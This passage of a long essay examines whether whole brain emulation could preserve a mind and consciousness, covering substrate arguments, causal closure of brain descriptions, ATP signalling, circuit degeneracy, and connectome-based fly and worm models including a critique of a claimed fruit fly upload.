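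The more serious problem for uploading is that James's conclusion could be true even if premise 2 is false. Suppose that pain is a particular chemical process in neurons, and that this process makes animals withdraw from harm. Selection would preserve it for that effect, so the match between pain and harm would be no coincidence. A silicon chip might cause the same withdrawal through a different process, just as an electric motor can turn a car's wheels without burning fuel. The chip would then feel no pain, even though pain is useful to animals. James gives a good reason to think that consciousness does something in us, but premise 2 also requires that anything that did the same thing would be conscious.

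Consciousness might also have begun as a by-product. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists against assuming that selection produced every feature for a purpose. Their best-known example came from St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Any building with a dome resting on rounded arches will have tapering triangular surfaces between the arches, which they called spandrels. The mosaics on the spandrels in St Mark's fit so well that a visitor might think the architects wanted the spandrels for the mosaics.

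Human blood is red because it carries oxygen with haemoglobin, which contains iron. Selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and the redness was a side effect. Octopus blood carries oxygen with a protein that contains copper instead, and it is blue. If consciousness is likewise a side effect of using neurons, an upload might do everything the brain did and lack consciousness, just as octopus blood carries oxygen without being red.

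James's observation is the best objection to this hypothesis. The colour of the blood in an animal's vessels does nothing for the animal, so there is no reason for it to match the animal's needs. But experience does match them, often in considerable detail. For example, hunger grows as the body runs short of food and fades during a meal.

A defender of the by-product hypothesis could answer that evolution later made use of consciousness, as the mosaic-makers in Venice made use of the spandrels. Neurons would at first have been conscious only because of what they are made of. Their experiences would then have begun to affect behaviour, allowing selection to adjust which experiences occurred when. This would explain the match, but consciousness would still depend on a particular material. The idea is hard to test because we learn about people's experiences from their speech and behaviour, and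 replacing neurons with parts that did the same job would not change either. There currently seems to be no positive evidence for it, but it is a coherent way for premise 2 to be false.

*The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) notes that even Block, an opponent of functionalism, expects consciousness to correlate with something functionally important in creatures that evolved. But a correlation among evolved creatures may not extend to machines. Red blood and oxygen transport always go together in mammals, but this wouldn't be a good reason to expect an artificial oxygen carrier to be red.

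### Would aliens be conscious?

One way to get beyond the creatures on Earth is to consider life elsewhere. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue that consciousness can occur in substantially different materials. They have three premises:

1. The universe contains, at some time or other, at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
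2. These species consist of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species with different materials are conscious.

A species is behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whether or not it is conscious. A thousand such species in the observable universe would be about one for every billion galaxies. A survey that Pober and Schwitzgebel cite found a median estimate of more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime, though some astrobiologists think that Earth may have the only one.

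Pober and Schwitzgebel support their second premise with examples from chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a set of 20 amino acids that is close to optimal in some respects, but one search found thousands of alternative sets that do as well on the same measures. Life in a very different environment might also use different elements. In sulphuric acid, which forms clouds on Venus, silicon can form many more stable compounds than in water. Living things there might still build their large molecules around chains of carbon, but use silicon for some of the functions that oxygen and nitrogen serve on Earth. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that life with silicon chains instead of carbon ones is probably impossible.

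The third premise rests on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the default assumption that we don't occupy a special position in the universe. Their version is that humans are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness among behaviourally sophisticated beings. If only 2% of such species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them, though less so at 20%. If there were a thousand such species, 20% would be 200, and Pober and Schwitzgebel think it unlikely that all 200 would share our chemistry, because they see no reason why a species with different chemistry would have the kind of functional deficit that might explain a lack of consciousness.

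The most important objection is that our being conscious may not be a matter of luck. Suppose there are 1,000 sophisticated species, and compare the hypothesis that all of them are conscious with the hypothesis that only one is. If humans are like a random draw from the 1,000, the chance that we would be conscious is 100% on the first hypothesis and 0.1% on the second, so our consciousness would favour the first by a factor of 1,000. But perhaps only a conscious being can be an observer. Any observer would then find itself conscious on both hypotheses, and our consciousness would favour neither.

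Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that if observers must be conscious, we can't use their principle to determine whether sophisticated aliens in general are conscious. They answer that "observer" could instead mean any being with sufficiently sophisticated behaviour, in which case the principle already compares us with the right group. This makes the principle usable but doesn't show that the behavioural definition is correct, so the appeal to luck seems less secure than it first appears.

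A simpler argument doesn't depend on luck. If two species plan ahead, use language and fly spaceships, but only one is conscious, some important difference between them should explain why. Schwitzgebel applies similar reasoning to biological naturalism in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* and puts the burden of proof on its defenders. They could reply that the important difference might be in the materials, but they would then have to explain why our materials produce consciousness and another species' do not. It isn't enough that ours are the only ones we know about.

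The Copernican argument applies less clearly to machines. Schwitzgebel and Pober make an exception for "consciousness mimics", whose seemingly conscious behaviour is best explained by the fact that they were modelled on conscious beings for an audience. Language models are an example, because their training rewards them for matching human text. An upload would also be modelled on a human, but it would copy the internal causes of the person's behaviour, and those causes would explain the upload's behaviour. In workshop slides, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say that their arguments against robot consciousness don't apply to AI that isn't built on mimicry. If engineers kept adjusting an inaccurate upload until the person's friends found it convincing, mimicry would be at least part of the explanation for its behaviour.

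Even if an upload isn't a mimic, its hardware may be unsuitable. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about silicon chips. Pober thinks we should assume a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and that their joint argument gives no such reason for current chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that consciousness doesn't need our own material, we have no good reason to exclude any other material that can support sophisticated enough behaviour. The aliens in their argument are all living things that evolved, so the argument can't show that something could be conscious without being alive.

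Pober and Schwitzgebel also grant that *humanlike* consciousness might require biology very much like ours, down to fine details of how neurons work. This is consistent with their conclusion, because an alien's experiences could be quite unlike a human's. But an upload is a copy of a human brain. If its builders want it to have the same kind of experience as the original, it isn't enough that consciousness is possible in other materials.

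## Is there a level of brain description below which details can be ignored?

Nobody could build an upload by testing every molecule in a brain to see whether it mattered. The builder would have to choose a level of description, such as neurons and their spikes, and ignore most of what lies below it. This can work only if the brain has a suitable level. In *Is the mind a program?*, McLean sets out three conditions for one:

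1. It is simple enough for a classical computer on Earth to simulate.
2. It is causally closed.
3. It fixes the experience, so somebody who fully understood how brain states relate to experiences could work out from the description alone what the experience was like.

McLean's first candidate is a description of neurons' spikes alone. One of his readers put the number of synapses in a human brain at 200 to 300 trillion. If a model needed only one number for the strength of each synapse, a large computer could already store all those numbers. McLean doubts that this description is causally closed. If something other than spikes affects when neurons fire, the builder has to add it, and each addition makes the model harder to run.

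Simplicity and closure are not enough by themselves. A description that counts every possible brain state as the same state is simple, and its predictions are always right because it has only one state to predict, but it contains no information about what the person is experiencing. A description can also determine what is happening now without being closed. A photograph of a swinging pendulum shows where the pendulum is but not which way it is moving, so we can't use it to predict where the pendulum will be next. Similarly, the spikes at one moment might determine what somebody is experiencing then, but not what they will experience a second later.

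Neuroscientists can test whether a level of description is closed by checking whether the brain's state at that level is enough to predict its later states at the same level. They have no comparable test of whether that level determines the experience.

### Measuring how closed a level is

Charlie Steiner, commenting on McLean's post, objected that almost no interesting system is perfectly closed. His laptop had a wiring problem that affected its behaviour, yet nobody would include the wiring in an abstract model of a computer. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees, and said he was claiming that descriptions of the brain are less closed than people might expect. Assessing that claim requires a way to measure closure.

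Let x be the full state of the brain, and let F be the true rule that takes each state to the next. A coarse-graining, φ, is a function that discards some of the detail in x, and G is a simplified rule that uses only what remains. We can let the brain take its next step and then discard the detail, which gives φ(F(x)). Or we can discard the detail first and then apply the simplified rule, which gives G(φ(x)). The error is the distance d between the two results:

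error(x) = d(φ(F(x)), G(φ(x)))

A level is perfectly closed if the error is zero for every state. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) define the closure defect as the largest error over a chosen set of states. They count a level as approximately closed if this defect is within a chosen tolerance.

For example, suppose a patch of brain has an activity r and an energy supply a, both normally equal to 1, and its activity at the next step is 0.8r + 0.2a. If a builder leaves out the energy supply by assuming it is always 1, the simplified rule is 0.8r + 0.2, and the error in one step is 0.2 × |a − 1|. This error is at most 0.01 if the energy supply stays within 5% of normal, but 0.1 if the supply falls by half.

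Small errors can also add up. In this example, each step shrinks any existing difference to 80% of its size, so the total error never exceeds 0.05 as long as the supply stays within 5% of normal. If each step instead enlarged differences by 20%, the same small errors could total almost 1.9 after 20 steps.

A claim about closure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a distance, a range of conditions, a length of time and a tolerance. Rafael Harth, another of McLean's readers, suggested that a working laptop might be 99.9% closed, and that the open question was whether some description of the brain could reach perhaps 95%. These figures are hard to interpret because he didn't say what they were percentages of.

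Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, define closure by how much the lower level helps with prediction. If X is the detailed process and Z is the simplified one, Z is informationally closed when:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

In this equation, I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that the full history of every detail predicts the higher level's future no better than the higher level's own history does. Rosas and colleagues compare such a level to software. When a computer runs c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in its transistors.

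They prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure as they define it. However, researchers can use this result to draw firm conclusions about what would happen if the system were changed only when they can observe all of it, which is a serious limitation for the brain. If the supply of ATP stayed constant during a recording, knowing its level would not improve predictions of the spikes, so the spikes might look closed, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the neurons would fire the same way without ATP.

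Believing that brains have software-like levels also doesn't require believing that computers can be conscious. Anil Seth, who co-wrote the paper, thinks that a conscious machine may have to resemble a living thing.

### Would evolution produce a clean level?

McLean expects the brain to have poor closure, partly because a brain only has to run one mind, separating software from hardware takes energy, and evolved parts become entrenched. One could object that brains load new software when people learn new skills. McLean answers that the brain is still running the same program with different inputs, just as a web browser is the same program whichever site its user visits.

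But a brain does have to preserve its mind while its own parts change, even if it never has to move that mind to another brain. Neurons replace most of their proteins within days or weeks, yet people keep some memories for decades. If a memory depended on individual molecules, it would disappear when they broke down. Brains that don't depend on individual molecules would therefore have had a selective advantage. They could still depend on particular kinds of molecule, because a neuron usually replaces a protein with another copy of the same protein.

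Rosas and colleagues suggest another reason why organisms might have closed levels. To survive, an organism has to control itself and its surroundings, and some things are much easier to control than others. Warming a glass of water is easy, for example, but changing the momentum of one chosen molecule in it is almost impossible. An organism that can only control large-scale quantities will do better if those quantities reliably determine what happens next. This seems plausible, but the quantities might be ones such as body temperature and blood pressure, so it doesn't show that the brain has a closed level containing everything relevant to thought, let alone experience.

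The argument from energy is limited too, because the need to save energy is a good reason to expect brains to be noisier than computers, but a weaker reason to expect that their molecular details carry information the mind relies on. In the comments on a later post by McLean, *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, Byrnes explained that ordinary computer chips use a lot of power to keep every signal far above the background noise, so programmers hardly ever have to worry about a bit flipping by accident. A system could save power by tolerating more noise and still do its job. For example, a suitably designed program could classify images correctly even if a small fraction of its bits flipped at random.

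### ATP as fuel and signal

McLean's main example of such a detail is ATP, and he takes it from a 2022 paper by Rosa Cao. Neurons use this fuel, for instance, to run the pumps that maintain the difference in charge across their membranes. An upload would run on electricity, so its builder might assume that ATP could go. But Cao points out that ATP also affects how neurons signal to one another:

- Astrocytes, which are a type of glia, use ATP to pass on waves of calcium, and these waves alter the activity of neurons.
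- ATP outside cells breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to fire. Adenosine seems to be one of the main causes of the growing need for sleep during the day.
- ATP inside neurons is a source of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule that can change a neuron's response to its next stimulus in less than a second.
- Cyclic AMP also helps to regulate the release of calcium from stores inside the cell, which can have a large effect on how readily a neuron releases its neurotransmitter.

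If a builder replaced ATP with electrical power alone, the upload might never feel sleepy, and its neurons might respond differently from moment to moment.

McLean asks whether a model could avoid this by using the average density of ATP and ignoring its fluctuations. He is doubtful, because the density could affect how neurons fire in so many ways. But the size of the error depends on how much each effect changes when the density changes, and we can't learn that by counting the effects.

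Cyclic AMP is a good example. Cells make it from ATP, which is far more abundant, at a rate that depends largely on signals arriving at receptors on the cell's surface. A small change in ATP might therefore make little difference, so a model could track cyclic AMP and treat the supply of ATP as constant.

A model that held adenosine constant would leave out the daily cycle of sleepiness. But adenosine builds up slowly, so a single number for each brain region might be enough to capture that cycle. The calcium waves would be harder to include, since a model would have to follow them as they spread. Some neurons also have channels that open when ATP runs low, which makes these neurons less active. The amount of ATP acts as a signal in these cells, so a model with a constant supply would get their activity wrong whenever the brain was short of energy.

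ATP is therefore good evidence that a description of spikes alone isn't closed. It is much weaker evidence that no practical level is closed, because a model could represent most of these effects with chemical concentrations, without following individual molecules. The builder could also ignore any influence on those concentrations that changed the result by less than the tolerance.

### How exact does the copy have to be?

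The right tolerance depends on what the upload is supposed to preserve, and much of the disagreement between McLean and his critics comes from this. In the comments on *Is the mind a program?*, Byrnes imagined that the manager of his building tossed a coin to decide whether to set the thermostat to 20°C or 20.1°C. The difference would slightly change the temperature of his brain, and therefore how much neurotransmitter a few synapses released. Eventually he might have completely different trains of thought, and perhaps make a different decision about something he was undecided on. But he would still be himself, with the same kind of conscious experience. If so, an upload doesn't have to reproduce the effects of every tiny change in temperature.

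Byrnes made a similar point with the video game *Super Mario 64*. A programmer could compile its source code for two chips that round numbers slightly differently. A long enough sequence of button presses would lead to different results on each, but both would clearly be running the same game, with the same levels and movement. He thinks a person's memories, goals and skills are like these stable features, whereas the exact moment the person glances at a pair of scissors is like a rounding error.

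It does seem unreasonable to demand identical trajectories. But the game is an easier case than the brain, because programmers can read its source code to find out which features are part of the game and which depend on the chip. Nobody has source code for the mind, and the original problem is to find out whether anything like it exists.

McLean at first said that a claim about identical trains of thought was basically what he was arguing against, though he thought his arguments also counted against weaker claims. In the later discussion he supposed that temperatures in the brain fluctuate between 38°C and 39°C, and described three possibilities:

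1. A simulation works if its temperature stays at 38.5°C.
2. A simulation works only if its temperature varies, but random values between 38°C and 39°C are good enough.
3. A simulation fails even with random values, because the mind depends on patterns in the actual fluctuations.

McLean would count the level as closed in the first two cases. In the last, the builder would also have to simulate the flow of heat through the brain. This division is helpful because it suggests a test. Researchers with an accurate model of a piece of brain tissue could replace a detail with its average, then with random values, and see whether the model still worked.

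Byrnes's next example shows that even a systematic influence might not matter. Suppose the neurons that represent bananas in his brain happen to interfere slightly with those that represent the Red Army, so that once every five years or so, thinking about bananas brings the Red Army to mind. This isn't random noise, and a model without the interference would make a wrong prediction. But if a surgeon removed only the interference, Byrnes would obviously still be himself. One participant in the discussion suggested replacing causal closure with "abstraction adequacy", meaning that a description captures all the relevant features of the physical system. Byrnes thought this would be an improvement, but it leaves open which features are relevant, which is the main question for an upload.

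McLean has another reason for caring about exact sameness. He argues that if a simulation had a different experience from the brain it simulates, the program could not fully specify the experience, so something else, such as the hardware, must contribute to it. But this doesn't follow if the simulation and the brain receive different inputs. A chess program makes different moves against different opponents, but the program and the opponent's moves together still determine what it does. If random noise counts as an input, two copies of a mind could have different experiences without the hardware contributing anything beyond that noise.

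Herd accepted a weaker standard. He expected a rough simulation to have something very much like an average human experience, even if not precisely the experience of the person whose brain it copied. He argued that neurons carry enough information, and that this information changes quickly enough, to account for how rich conscious experience is and how fast it changes. Other mechanisms mostly help neurons pass on information or regulate how they do it, and he thought computers would be able to simulate all of this by around 2050.

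This is a reason to think that neurons carry most of the content of experience. But something that carries very little information can still have a large effect. One number might be enough to describe the level of adenosine in a brain region, far less information than the region's spikes carry, yet that level can help determine whether somebody is awake.

Harth challenged Herd with a paper that modelled brain activity from the brain's shape, without information about individual neurons. Herd replied that this would make simulation easier because the description was coarser. Harth doubted that the researchers would agree and proposed a bet. Herd's point seems right, since a computer can represent a shape, but a coarse model that reproduces broad patterns of activity might still leave out much of what a particular person is thinking.

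They could all be largely right. A description of the brain could be causally closed enough to give an upload a typical human experience, as Herd expects, but not enough to preserve the memories and character that Byrnes cares about. A description that preserved those could still fall short of the identical experience that McLean has in mind. Steiner made a related point when he said that we can use causal closure to work out what a "literally perfect simulation" would need, which may be more than anybody wants.

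### One rhythm from many different circuits

A 2009 article in The New Atlantis considered the argument that rough models of the brain are good enough because the brain produces order from disorderly parts. It pointed out that even if this is true, we don't know which details belong to the disorder and are safe to leave out. Small errors might cancel out or build up into large differences in behaviour.

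Some of the best evidence on this comes from a small circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Its neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in a regular order about once a second. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder investigated how precisely the circuit's components had to match one another to produce this rhythm.

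Their computer model had one cell for each of the three groups, with seven synapses between them. They used five versions of the first cell, five of the second and six of the third, which differed in how many ion channels of each type they had. This gave 150 combinations of cells. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, which gave 135,000 combinations of synapses. The researchers simulated every possible circuit:

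150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000

About 20% of the circuits fired in roughly the right pattern. The researchers compared these with recordings from lobsters on measures such as cycle length and burst timing. About 450,000 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, were within the natural range on every measure. Some of them produced almost indistinguishable rhythms even though their cells and synapses were very different.

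Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that structurally different parts or settings can produce the same result. It occurs in real animals as well as in models. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder reported that the strength of several currents in the same type of neuron varied two- to fourfold between individual crabs. The rhythm can't depend on an exact value for each current, since healthy animals have different ones.

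But almost 98% of the simulated circuits failed to meet the full standard, so the combination of values does matter. This makes it risky to use averages. Suppose a circuit works only if two of its settings multiply to 12. Circuits with settings of 2 and 6 or 6 and 2 both work, but a circuit with their average settings, 4 and 4, fails because those multiply to 16. Jorge Golowasch, Mark Goldman, Larry Abbott and Marder found a similar problem in 2002. They averaged the settings of a group of model neurons that behaved alike, and a model neuron built with those averages behaved differently. An upload might go wrong in the same way if its builder filled gaps in the scan with average values from other people's brains.

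Robustness also has limits. Lamont Tang and colleagues reported in 2010 that warming the crab's circuit from 7°C to 23°C made its rhythm about four times faster, but the groups of cells kept almost the same relative timing. When they raised the temperature further in a later study, the rhythm became irregular or stopped, though it recovered when the circuit cooled. It broke down differently in different animals, so stress revealed differences between circuits that looked much the same in normal conditions. Similarly, if a model is tested only in normal conditions, its closure defect might be small there and large elsewhere.

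These results are limited in two ways. Every one of the 20 million simulated circuits had ion channels, so the study showed that their numbers could vary, not that a model could leave them out. A rhythm is also much easier to preserve than a mind, because a human brain uses the same neurons for a huge number of tasks, and a change that leaves one task unaffected might disrupt another. The crab circuit makes it more plausible that many exact values in the brain don't matter, but it doesn't show which ones.

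### Where might the brain's scales separate?

Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "scale separation" for the assumption that there is a level of brain description below which details can be ignored. When processes happen on very different scales of size, time or energy, the larger or slower ones may not depend on the details of the smaller or faster ones. For example, physicists can predict how the main patterns of light in a laser grow and fade without tracking each atom. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, the scales don't separate, because small swirls keep affecting large ones.

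Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the brain's scales might separate at the synapse, in which case a simpler rule could replace the synapse's detailed chemistry. The separation might also occur between individual molecules and concentrations, so that a model would need to include how much of a chemical was present but not where each molecule was. They think it less likely that the activity of whole columns of neurons would be enough, and they say whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no scale separation.

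Very small events can affect experience. One of McLean's readers, Nate Showell, pointed out that people can sometimes see a single photon. A rod cell in the eye can respond to a photon that changes the shape of one molecule, because a chain of reactions amplifies the effect. An upload could reproduce this without a model of every molecule in the brain if its builder gave it an artificial eye that detected photons and sent the rest of the visual system the signal that a rod would have sent. Molecular events would be a greater problem if the brain amplified them everywhere, in ways that depended on exactly which molecule moved where.

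A clear gap between scales also isn't strictly necessary. Hilder and Sharma (2022), in *Quantitative coarse-graining of Markov chains*, studied random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. They found conditions under which a simplified process stays close to the full one, and calculated limits on the error, without assuming that the full process has separate fast and slow parts. Checking whether a brain meets such conditions would be difficult. But the result means that an overlap in time between processes, such as the one between cyclic AMP and spikes, doesn't by itself rule out a simplified model.

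Simulating a brain at a lower level takes more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10^18 operations per second for a model of spiking neurons, 10^22 if the model included ion channels and currents, and 10^25 if it also included the concentrations of signalling chemicals. An exascale supercomputer can manage about the first figure, and the third is ten million times greater. Simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take about 10^43 operations per second, a billion billion times more than the third. The molecular influences McLean lists are therefore a much greater obstacle to uploading if the mind depends on individual molecules than if it depends only on their concentrations.

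## How much detail have models of real brains left out?

Researchers have modeled single neurons, a fruit fly's brain and parts of larger brains while leaving out most of the biology. Comparing these models with real nervous systems can show which omissions have little effect on the simulated activity and which cause errors.

### One neuron from the cortex

The leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a neuron, describes the whole cell with a single voltage. Input spikes push the voltage up or down, it leaks back towards a resting value, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. A real pyramidal neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, where the inputs can strengthen or weaken one another before they reach the cell body.

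Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, estimated how much complexity the dendrites add. Their detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal neuron included 12 types of ion channel in each section of dendrite. They fed it random input spikes and recorded its output. They then trained artificial neural networks, made of layers of very simple units, to predict that output from the same inputs, one millisecond at a time.

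A single unit was enough to match an integrate-and-fire neuron, but matching the detailed neuron took seven layers of 128 units. This network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage at the cell body and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the team's research centre, estimates that one cortical neuron is equivalent to about 600 to 900 simple model neurons. A smaller network might also work, because training may not have found the smallest one that does. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that four layers did nearly as well as seven.

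Much of the complexity came from the NMDA receptor, whose effect depends on how active the cell already is. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed this receptor from the detailed simulation, a network with one layer of 128 units could match the simplified neuron. But inputs to the neuron's most distant dendrites, which had mattered a good deal, now had almost no influence on when it fired. A builder therefore can't save computing power by ignoring what NMDA receptors do. The seven-layer network reproduces their effect without containing any receptors.

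The match was close, though perhaps not close enough for an upload. Given one random millisecond with a spike and one without, the network gave the first a higher probability of containing a spike about 99.1% of the time. But because spikes are rare, even a low error rate can produce as many false spikes as real ones. If a neuron fires twice a second and a network wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of the remaining milliseconds, the network will produce about two false spikes a second. Some of these might be only a few milliseconds early or late, but in a brain they would become inputs to other neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues always gave their network the correct inputs, so they did not test whether errors would build up in a large circuit.

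The network's size also depends on what it has to predict. *Dendrites and Efficiency* reports that Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate. Exact spike times are harder to predict than averages, and nobody knows how precisely an uploaded mind would have to reproduce them. The 2020 study's target was itself a simulation, so the network could not reproduce anything the simulation left out.

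### A fly brain built from its wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, went much further in simplifying neurons. They modelled more than 125,000 neurons in an adult fly's brain, with about 50 million synaptic connections, and gave every neuron the same integrate-and-fire rule:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and T sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When a connected neuron fires, the input g jumps in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells, then fades within milliseconds. The neuron fires and resets when v reaches −45 millivolts. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others depends on its neurotransmitter, which was predicted separately. The researchers did not train the model. They took every setting except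 the strength per synapse from earlier work on flies.

When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every simulation with the real connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 with randomly shuffled strengths, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types that the model predicted would not move it, 4 did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types moved the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87% of them all. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or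 84% excluding this experiment.

Another of the model's correct predictions was harder to guess. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same cell in the grooming circuit, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would activate that cell strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed it. In the model, the second group also excited three inhibitory neurons that cancelled its effect on the cell.

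The model's failures point to some of the missing details. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so an inhibitory neuron activated by itself has no activity to suppress. This may be why the model was wrong about the cell type Phantom, which makes real flies extend the proboscis, perhaps by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. The model also lacks neuropeptides, which are small protein-like signalling molecules, and it underestimated the effect of the cell type Usnea. When the researchers blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the effect on the fly was the same as silencing the cell.

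The model by Shiu and colleagues also leaves out the shapes of neurons, differences between receptors, direct electrical connections between cells, and internal states such as hunger. They do not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate. The model is good evidence that wiring and neurotransmitter type largely determine which neurons take part in a few simple reflexes, but a reflex needs much less information than a memory or a train of thought.

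Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modeled a smaller part of the brain, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types from the pathways that detect motion. They knew how the neurons were connected, but not how quickly each type of neuron responded or how strong each type of synapse was. They gave neurons of the same type the same values, which reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers, and then trained the network by adjusting these numbers until it could detect motion in video clips.

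The team trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction of whether a neuron preferred brightening or dimming was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments. The models also identified the fly's two best-known types of motion-detecting neuron. With random values in place of trained ones, the wiring was still enough to predict responses to brightening and dimming well, but it was a poor guide to which direction of motion a neuron preferred.

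The 50 versions performed similarly with different settings, which is another case of degeneracy. Many sets of values will therefore do for a scientist who wants to know how flies see motion. This approach would be less useful for uploading a particular person, because training a model on a task that everybody can do would not recover the synaptic strengths that hold that person's memories.

### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

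In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself, and ate. The company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. That figure matches the share of Shiu and colleagues' predictions that held up in experiments. Those predictions came from a brain model without a body, so the figure doesn't measure how closely the simulated fly behaves like a real one.

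The company gave a more careful account two days later in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It had combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model with NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activate sensory neurons in the brain model.
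2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few neurons that would carry commands to the body, and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers move the body, which changes what the fly senses.

The team set by hand how strongly the brain's output affected the body. The leg controllers were trained to imitate how real flies walk. The video showed activity from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but Eon Systems calls this "somewhat decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did. Andregg acknowledged in his announcement that the brain model could not form long-term memories.

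The emulated brain helped to select which behaviour the fly performed, but the controllers carried it out. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* nevertheless says that the brain's "own circuit dynamics" drove the behaviours. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* says that a real fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, and that the simulation included none of them. It argues that a short script could have produced much the same video by making the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar, and otherwise walk.

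Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point with an experiment called *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, and trained an artificial network between them until the body walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so a lifelike walk is not enough to show that a model has captured a fly's brain. But the experiment doesn't show that just any wiring would have worked. One journal referee noted that worms wriggle rhythmically, so their wiring might supply a useful rhythm, and another asked the team to repeat the test with shuffled and random networks.

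Eon's fly needs the same test. Shiu and colleagues had already shown that shuffling the brain model usually stopped sugar from activating the feeding neuron, so the real wiring probably matters for when the simulated fly eats. There is no comparable evidence that it matters for how the fly walks. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, whose group helped build the visual model, said that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. The article also reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, whereas the company's post describes imitation and hand-chosen settings. Eon published no scientific paper or code with its announcement, so outsiders could not easily resolve the discrepancy.

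Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, one of the company's advisers, said he had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence. The fly is a useful demonstration of how to connect a brain model to a body, but it adds little to what Shiu and colleagues had already learned about which details a model can omit.

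### Signals that the wiring diagram doesn't show

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. If wiring were enough to predict a nervous system's activity, that should be easiest to show in this worm.

In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues tested this by using light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. They measured how signals travelled between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The results differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because neurons also communicate outside synapses. A neuron can release neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect any cell with the right receptor. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, so they can do more than slowly alter an animal's mood or appetite.

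Shiu and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect their own model to do badly in circuits that rely on such signals. But the worm's neuropeptides are no reason to think simulation is impossible, since a model could include a second set of connections, from each cell that releases a neuropeptide to each cell that can detect it. The necessary information about receptors is hard to get because electron microscopy mostly misses it.

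Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied what remains unknown about a network even when its wiring is completely known. They simulated a "teacher" network that stood in for a real brain, and a "student" network with the same connections but different properties in its neurons and synapses. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity. When the student learned only from what the teacher network did as a whole, its individual neurons often behaved quite differently from the teacher's, because the same wiring allowed many patterns of activity.

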